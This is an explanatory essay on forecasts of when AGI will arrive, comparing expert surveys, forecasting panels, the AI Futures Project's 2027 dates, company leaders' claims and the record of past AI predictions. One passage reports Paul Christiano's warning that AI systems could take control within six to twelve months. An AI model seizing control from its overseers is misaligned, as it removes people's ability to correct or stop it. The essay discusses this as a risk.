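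| FAOL, asked for years | 50% chance in 70 years | 2093 |
| FAOL, asked for probabilities | 10% chance within 50 years | Well after 2073 |

Only the first two dates are near the middle of the century. Many researchers may have no settled opinion about events so far away, and may make up an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Adamczewski mentions a similar view, that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". Researchers could also have an opinion that three of the four questions measure badly.

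The team also tried an indirect approach. It asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because human-level results in one area, such as speech recognition, do not imply that machines can do everything else.

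### Combining the two questions

Adamczewski argues that the tasks and occupations questions are two framings of one question, and that a headline result should use both. The reanalysis pools the answers to the two questions with equal weight and takes the median of the individual curves in each year. The combined forecast reaches 50% in 2073.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
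| HLMI only, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row has 2110 where the original paper has 2116, a small difference that does not affect the argument.

A sceptic could object that this repeats the problem of the four respondents. One question gives a date in the 2040s, the other a date in the 2110s, and neither supports the combined date. Adamczewski has a good reply. The team already blends the two ways of asking for a date, so anyone who rejects blending on principle should also reject 2047 and report four separate results.

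The practical reason to combine the two results is that people do not report them equally often. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

However, 2073 is not a corrected version of 2047. It depends on giving the questions equal weight, which is reasonable but arbitrary, and on using the median, which Adamczewski had "very low" confidence was better than the mean. The median also makes the group look more certain than it is. The gap between the dates given a 20% and an 80% chance is 79 years in the HLMI forecast but only 55 in the combined one, even though the combined one includes a second set of answers that disagrees sharply with the first.

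Adamczewski was far more confident about showing the range of opinion. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Adamczewski would prefer people not to quote a 50% date, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is an improvement, but readers still can't see the disagreement unless the range is included.

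### Who answers

The survey team can easily measure the effect of wording because it chooses the wording, but it cannot control who replies. Answers from the 85% who did not respond in 2023 could have moved the median date either way.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to critics of the method in an October 2025 piece for AI Impacts, arguing that a 15% response rate is normal or better for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, which recruited people in a similar way, got 4%. This is a fair answer to the charge that the team did a poor job, but a sample with a typical response rate can still be biased if the people who replied think differently from those who did not.

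The team's comparison of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents is more useful. The two groups differed in gender, citations and region, and people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. The industry gap could matter because companies build the leading systems. But the team found no significant link between most of these characteristics and HLMI dates. Neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference.

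Region made a small difference. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had been undergraduates in Asia, and with equal response rates their share would probably have been about 46%. Correcting for this would make the aggregate date a little under a year earlier, whereas changing the form of the answer moved it by 17 years.

Other answers in the Grace survey are opinions, which nobody can look up. The most natural worry about the dates is that people fascinated by advanced AI were more willing to take part. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain it would arrive by 2047, leaving them out would lower the average probability of HLMI by that year from 50% to about 46%.

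Grace also said that the 2024 invitation included a link where people could explain why they declined. Of the tens of thousands of non-respondents, twelve used it, and two of those said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are too few to draw conclusions about the rest.

Grace concedes that "experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable", and that their answers vary so much that most must be very inaccurate, though the average might still be good. Grace also accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take part. If researchers who took part only because of the extra money gave much the same dates as everyone else, non-response bias would be less of a concern.

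## Panels, forecasters and company insiders in 2026

The latest AI Impacts survey dates from December 2024, so it is a poor guide to what informed people believed in 2026. Other groups gave forecasts that year, some more than two decades apart. In the spring, a standing panel of several hundred experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. In November, a small team of specialist forecasters wrote that a machine able to replace every human AI researcher would probably exist in 2027.

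### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Of these, 119 work on AI policy and 68 are economists, so the people who build AI systems are a minority. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, whose past forecasts were scored and found accurate, and about 1,400 members of the public.

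In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

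The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A system that outperformed 90% of lawyers and 90% of programmers would still not meet it if it could not do as well against tax inspectors. In most other ways the definition is easier to meet than HLMI, which covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

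The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives at some point, and people who quote it without that condition make the experts sound more confident than they were. Multiplying the conditional figures by the 80% chance that AGI ever arrives gives rough overall figures.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

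If the overall chance rises in a straight line between the last two rows, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers and may come from different people.

The wording of the question, by contrast, probably pushes the date later. Panellists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists, which is likely to be some time after it first exists, because testing a new system against professionals in every office occupation will take time. If a qualifying system appeared in 2046 and took four years to convince most of the panel, the correct answer would be 2050. A company might also keep such a system for its own use, in which case the system would not count.

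The threshold is also somewhat unclear. A footnote in the institute's account words it differently, requiring a commercial system to beat "the top human performance" at nearly all non-physical work. The best person in an occupation may be far better than someone at the 90th percentile, so a panellist using the footnote's version would reasonably give a later date.

An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem, because its answers usually can't be treated as probabilities. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. Panellists could all expect 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be sure that a majority would not. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the project's launch announcement, disputed whether the answers could count as probabilities. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly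 for the probability of a majority.

The panel thinks AI could matter more by 2040 than its AGI date suggests. The institute asked how AI would rank by then on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technologies, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, well above their chance of roughly 20% for AGI by 2039, although a few high answers can raise an average more than a median. Some panellists evidently think AI could change society as much as agriculture did without meeting the definition of AGI, or before most of the panel agrees that it has.

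LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can also see how fast they change their minds. Among experts who answered this question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both changes are small given how quickly AI progressed in those nine months.

The ninth wave, which ran until 10 June, was about major harms from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the next was to be about benefits. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts published in November, still used the 2050 figure. The panel therefore gave its date before the events that led other forecasters to revise theirs that autumn.

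### From a measured speed-up to a date in 2027

The best known of those other forecasters are at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. The group forecasts several milestones, each harder to reach than the one before:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
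- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 that everyone on their team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Individual members gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI that dominates top experts would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the team's earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

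The main new evidence was a METR report on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, roughly 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does.

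The step from a speed-up to a date is easiest to see in a simplified form:

W = ∫₀^T s(t) dt

- W is the progress still needed, measured in months of work at the historical pace.
- s(t) is the pace t months from now, as a multiple of the historical pace.
- T is the number of months until the milestone.

Suppose 24 months of progress remain before someone builds a superhuman AI researcher. If the pace doubles and stays there, that progress takes 12 months. At the two ends of METR's range, it takes 18 months or 8 months. If the pace starts at double and then grows by 10% a month, because better AI speeds up the work on even better AI, it takes about 8 months. The 24 months is an invented figure. The real figure is the hardest number to find, because nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher and measured the distance to it.

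The team estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the judgement of which ideas to pursue, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI staff say it speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
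| Extend the growth in the research speed-up from each point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Filter the group's full model for futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method uses a computer model to simulate many possible futures, each with different assumptions about factors such as how quickly research gets harder. The team kept only the futures that matched the measured speed-up and looked at their dates. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this implies that the speed-up grew less steeply.

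Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise, but this surprise was very large. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The February date therefore comes from the few simulated futures that reached that speed-up, and an observation this unlikely may mean that the model itself is wrong. The team looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main result.

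The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears because much of the data comes from one company over a short period. If METR's estimate is too high, that error makes several of the dates too early.

How much of the speed-up comes from AI is also uncertain. The rate of progress on Epoch AI's index of general capability had already nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, before coding agents could have helped researchers much. Companies may have been scaling up new training methods from a very low base, which gives fast progress for a while and then becomes expensive. If the recent acceleration has a similar cause, it could fade before the milestone is reached.

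The condition about a deliberate slowdown also matters. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown and call it incredibly urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the milestone has a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, that a slowdown has a 25% chance, and that any slowdown would prevent the milestone that year. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% = 45%, so "likely in 2027" is no longer true.

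### A year of moving dates

The same group had spent 2025 moving its dates later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, and the group's later posts add newer ones.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
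| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so these forecasts don't form a single series, but the direction is clear. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

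Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their median forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. They had previously thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing METR's revised tasks and several new models, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new doubling rate. The change rests more on judgement than measurement, since no experiment shows what time horizon is enough to replace a company's engineers.

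The group's August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published less than three months before the November surprise, moved the dates only slightly earlier. The group thought the model and the evidence behind it had noticeably improved, and felt somewhat more confident.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, went through a similar reversal. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged timelines of under three years about half as likely as before. By the following year, Greenblatt had revised the forecast again because two successive sets of new models had beaten expectations, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains.

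Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But if a few months of new models can move a date by a year or two in either direction, the date is much less certain than a single year suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, explains part of the reason in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026): when progress feeds on itself, small differences in how fast it accelerates produce very different dates.

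### Other forecasters, company leaders and sceptics

METR's report on Anthropic changed other minds too. Mowshowitz's November survey of reactions includes Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers and now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. This is a warning about a risk rather than a median date, since someone could think such a takeover only 10% likely within a year and still want a pause.

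Mowshowitz thinks these changes go in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, gives dates between these and the expert panel's. Longterm Wiki reports its forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. These figures are from April 2026 at the latest, so they do not reflect the autumn's news. Alongside this much earlier forecast, the same entry describes the "current expert consensus" as a 50% chance between 2040 and 2050.

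Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says Anthropic appears to be the only AI company with an official date and gives reasons to doubt that date.

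The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with people at Google and OpenAI, have since signed a joint statement. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories add that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that this prediction has no definition, so nobody will know how to score it.

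The sceptics discussed earlier dispute different steps of the argument. Yann LeCun thinks that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI, so he would not count faster scaling as progress towards it. Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real offices. If they do so by as much as he estimates, forecasts based on METR's time horizons start from too high an estimate of current ability. This objection applies more to the AI Futures Project's original model than to its November update, which relies mainly on the observed pace of research at Anthropic. But some of that evidence comes from staff reports of their own productivity, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

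### The AI100 report

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on the same day as the AI Futures update. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a twelve-person panel led by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. The panel includes Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey in which 2061 was the forecast date for human-level machines.

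The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks scaling is running into limits. New high-quality data is scarce, and the computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

None of the report's twelve main conclusions gives a date for AGI. In the last one, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that if it continues, the next five should "surprise us just as much". The panel also points out that AI is transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach.

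This is a cautious position but not a forecast of slow progress. If scaling alone can no longer drive progress, forecast dates that assume ever larger models are doubtful, but a shift to better reasoning could keep progress just as fast. The panel had good reason to avoid a date. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice for a talk by Wooldridge, lists among its topics why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. The report itself includes the warning that it "will be out of date by the time you read it".

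### Disagreement about words and disagreement about pace

The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ partly because they are about different events. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at one kind of work, inside one company, at any price the company will pay. To count as AGI under LEAP's definition, a system must do well in every office occupation, be on sale, cost at most five times as much as a worker and convince most of a panel. Such a researcher could exist for years before a system met LEAP's definition.

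But definitions cannot explain most of the gap. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks. The first requires better performance, yet members of the AI Futures team give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The requirements for cost, sale and agreement could explain a delay of a few years, but hardly one of more than a decade.

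Forecasts of a single measurement show the disagreement about pace. In its eighth wave, LEAP asked when an AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The best time horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight required about 2.4 more doublings. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months, that would take about ten months, until early 2027. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

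The experts' two answers were not very consistent. The median expert also forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For it to take until 2030, doublings after 2026 would have to be much slower. Some experts may have had a reason to expect a slowdown, but others may have answered the two questions without comparing them. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

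The other part of the disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures team expects superhuman AI researchers to produce systems better than people at almost everything soon afterwards, and Mowshowitz agrees. Someone who thinks new abilities require years of experiments, more chips or experience inside ordinary workplaces can accept a date of 2027 for automated researchers and still give a date decades later for LEAP's AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute considered this mechanism important enough to build LEAP's fourth wave around it, as it explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

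Opinion on automated research has changed a lot. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

LEAP's members answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so some of them might now give earlier dates. But their forecasts changed slowly between the first and eighth waves, which suggests that most would not have moved their dates as far as the 2020s.

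### What each group knows and what it stands to gain

Company leaders know the most about models that outsiders have not seen. But they also need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and AGI in a year or two is a better reason to invest than AGI in the 2050s. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that chief executives' incentives are so strong that outsiders should treat their dates as weak evidence, however able the executives are. There is also a selection effect, because people who think AGI is a century away seldom found companies to build it. Anthropic gave its date in advice to the government on AI policy, and a near date makes that advice seem more urgent.

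The AI Futures Project has the opposite aim, since it wants governments and companies to slow down, but early dates for AGI help its case too. It depends on donations, and its best-known work has 2027 in the title. In 2025 it published later dates even though they made that title look wrong, which is some evidence of good faith. But its members chose this work because they already thought AGI might come soon, and that may make them quicker to believe that progress is accelerating.

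LEAP's experts have less to gain from any particular date. But academics who predict AGI in 2027 risk their reputations if they are wrong, while few people will remember a wrong forecast about 2050. Many of the panel's economists and policy specialists know how slowly organisations change, which helps them predict AI's effects but may lead them to give later dates for what AI can do. They must also rely on published results, which may be months behind the companies' internal work.

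Superforecasters have the best evidence of forecasting skill, but it comes mainly from political and economic questions that were settled within a few years. In a 2022 tournament, about thirty of them gave roughly a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The superforecasters on LEAP now give about a 40% chance that most of its panel will agree by 2047 that AGI exists. The two questions are not identical, but the difference suggests that even the most cautious group with a measured record has shifted substantially towards earlier dates.

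## How earlier forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but people have been predicting the progress of AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The best-known early predictions expected human-level AI far too soon, while more recent forecasts about particular abilities have mostly expected them too late, most of all in mathematics.

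### Simon, Minsky and their contemporaries

Herbert Simon, who had worked on the General Problem Solver, wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985, he expected something close to what survey researchers now call full automation of labour (FAOL).

Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers of the Dartmouth project, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation from 1967 ended in the 1990s, when the most famous AI system could only play chess. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted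 him, and the much longer period in his own book is some reason to believe him.

These quotations are a poor guide to what researchers of the time thought, because people repeat the boldest failures rather than the cautious ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found six public predictions from before 1980, all of which expected human-level AI within 30 years. Yet the median answer in Donald Michie's 1972 survey, which offered only a few coarse options, was 50 years. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, that answer will have been ten or fifteen years too early, which is respectable for a forecast spanning about sixty years.

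### Ninety-five dated predictions

The best-known study of earlier AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

The study found that 21 of the 62 predictions it attributed to experts (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts (39%). That distance is convenient for predictors because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too distant to be checked for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's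 expected life, so the data did not support it.

They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like the 15 predictions that had already failed. Both comparisons had serious problems.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each prediction was reached. The column's label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them, so an expert who used a model or an argument counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other people appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field.

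| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some are very small. AGI researchers and futurists made most of the forecasts that cluster 10 to 25 years ahead.

The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI within 10 years, another within 20 and a third within 30. By 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of these six failures are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions therefore have shorter time horizons than average even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the failures had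 nearly the same mix of horizons as the whole set, that would suggest that habits did change.

AI Impacts later cleaned the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing ones, which left 65 predictions. Among predictions since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI by 2033, and the median researcher in other parts of AI expected it by 2051. Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, which makes sense if people with exciting views are more willing to publish them. This is a reason to prefer surveys to collections of quotations.

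Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, which fits one of the original suspicions, that the predicted date keeps moving back. This can be rational, though it looks bad for the predictors. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always give a median date 20 years away, because the chance of 20 years passing without it is 0.966^20, or about 50%. But someone whose forecast stays 20 years away for this reason is using no evidence about AI's progress.

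Armstrong and Sotala's second reason for doubt does not depend on the faulty column. Experts do best at tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts AGI gets that kind of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they asked how anyone would estimate when mathematicians would do it.

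### The milestones in the 2016 survey

Researchers do get feedback on smaller predictions. The 2016 survey of conference authors asked about 32 specific tasks as well as human-level AI, and Levermore (2023) checked which of those tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. Levermore estimated that respondents had expected AI to achieve about nine by then, and judged that it had achieved ten.

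The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. The respondents would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner.

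The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace, but less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI achieved, would have scored 0.215, almost exactly the researchers' score, though nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore's method also penalised the researchers slightly by rounding their probabilities down. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, they had expected AI to match a shop assistant at folding laundry around 2022, but it had not done so by the time Levermore checked.

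*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows that the survey's question about Go was when AI would beat the best players after practising on only as many games as they had played. This is much harder than what DeepMind's AlphaGo had done when it beat the champion Lee Sedol, two months before the survey opened in May 2016. The paper estimates that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. The aggregate forecast for the harder feat was about 2034, and Levermore found that no system had managed it by early 2023. The survey therefore does not support the common use of Go as an example of how slow researchers expected AI to be.

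Later respondents misjudged even what AI could already do. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. Only months later, Levermore judged that it could do so. Forecasters who misjudge current abilities by five years have little chance of being right about 2047, unless their errors happen to cancel out.

### Mathematics

The largest errors have been in mathematics. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, with some questions on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had also given the actual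 results on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, chances of between 7% and 20%, while experts had given them between 21% and 44%.

If the four questions had been unrelated, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast large language models improved, so the misses are more like one big mistake than four independent ones.

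The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected that by 2024 machines would capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general tendency to underrate new technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

Forecasters have more than once underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems that can take specialists days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was passed by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 24%. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which he reports was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and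 reached 94% in September 2026.

The errors were even larger for problems that no human had solved. In December 2024 the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, 21 months later, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

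| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folding laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2016 survey: about 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Beating the best Go players after only as much practice as they have had | 2016 survey: about 2034 | Not by February 2023 |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | 2022 tournament: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) by 2025 | July 2025 |
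| FrontierMath score | Todd, on the 2025 panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a test of hard programming | Todd, on the 2025 panel: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | December 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |

One event that happens decades before its median forecast date does not prove the forecast wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040.

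But it was one of many successes. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses 372 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on one day in October. Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote of having thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was settled six weeks later.

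### Which forecasters did best

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

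Todd also scored his own forecasts. In a March 2025 article, he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. Of the article's rough projections for the end of 2026, he now counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. Of five formal forecasts he made later, three fell within the range he gave and two were much too slow. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

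Todd blames two errors for most of his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also assumed test scores would rise in a straight line. If a system's score goes from 2% to 4% in one period and keeps doubling, it will reach 64% after four more periods. A straight-line forecast would be only 12%.

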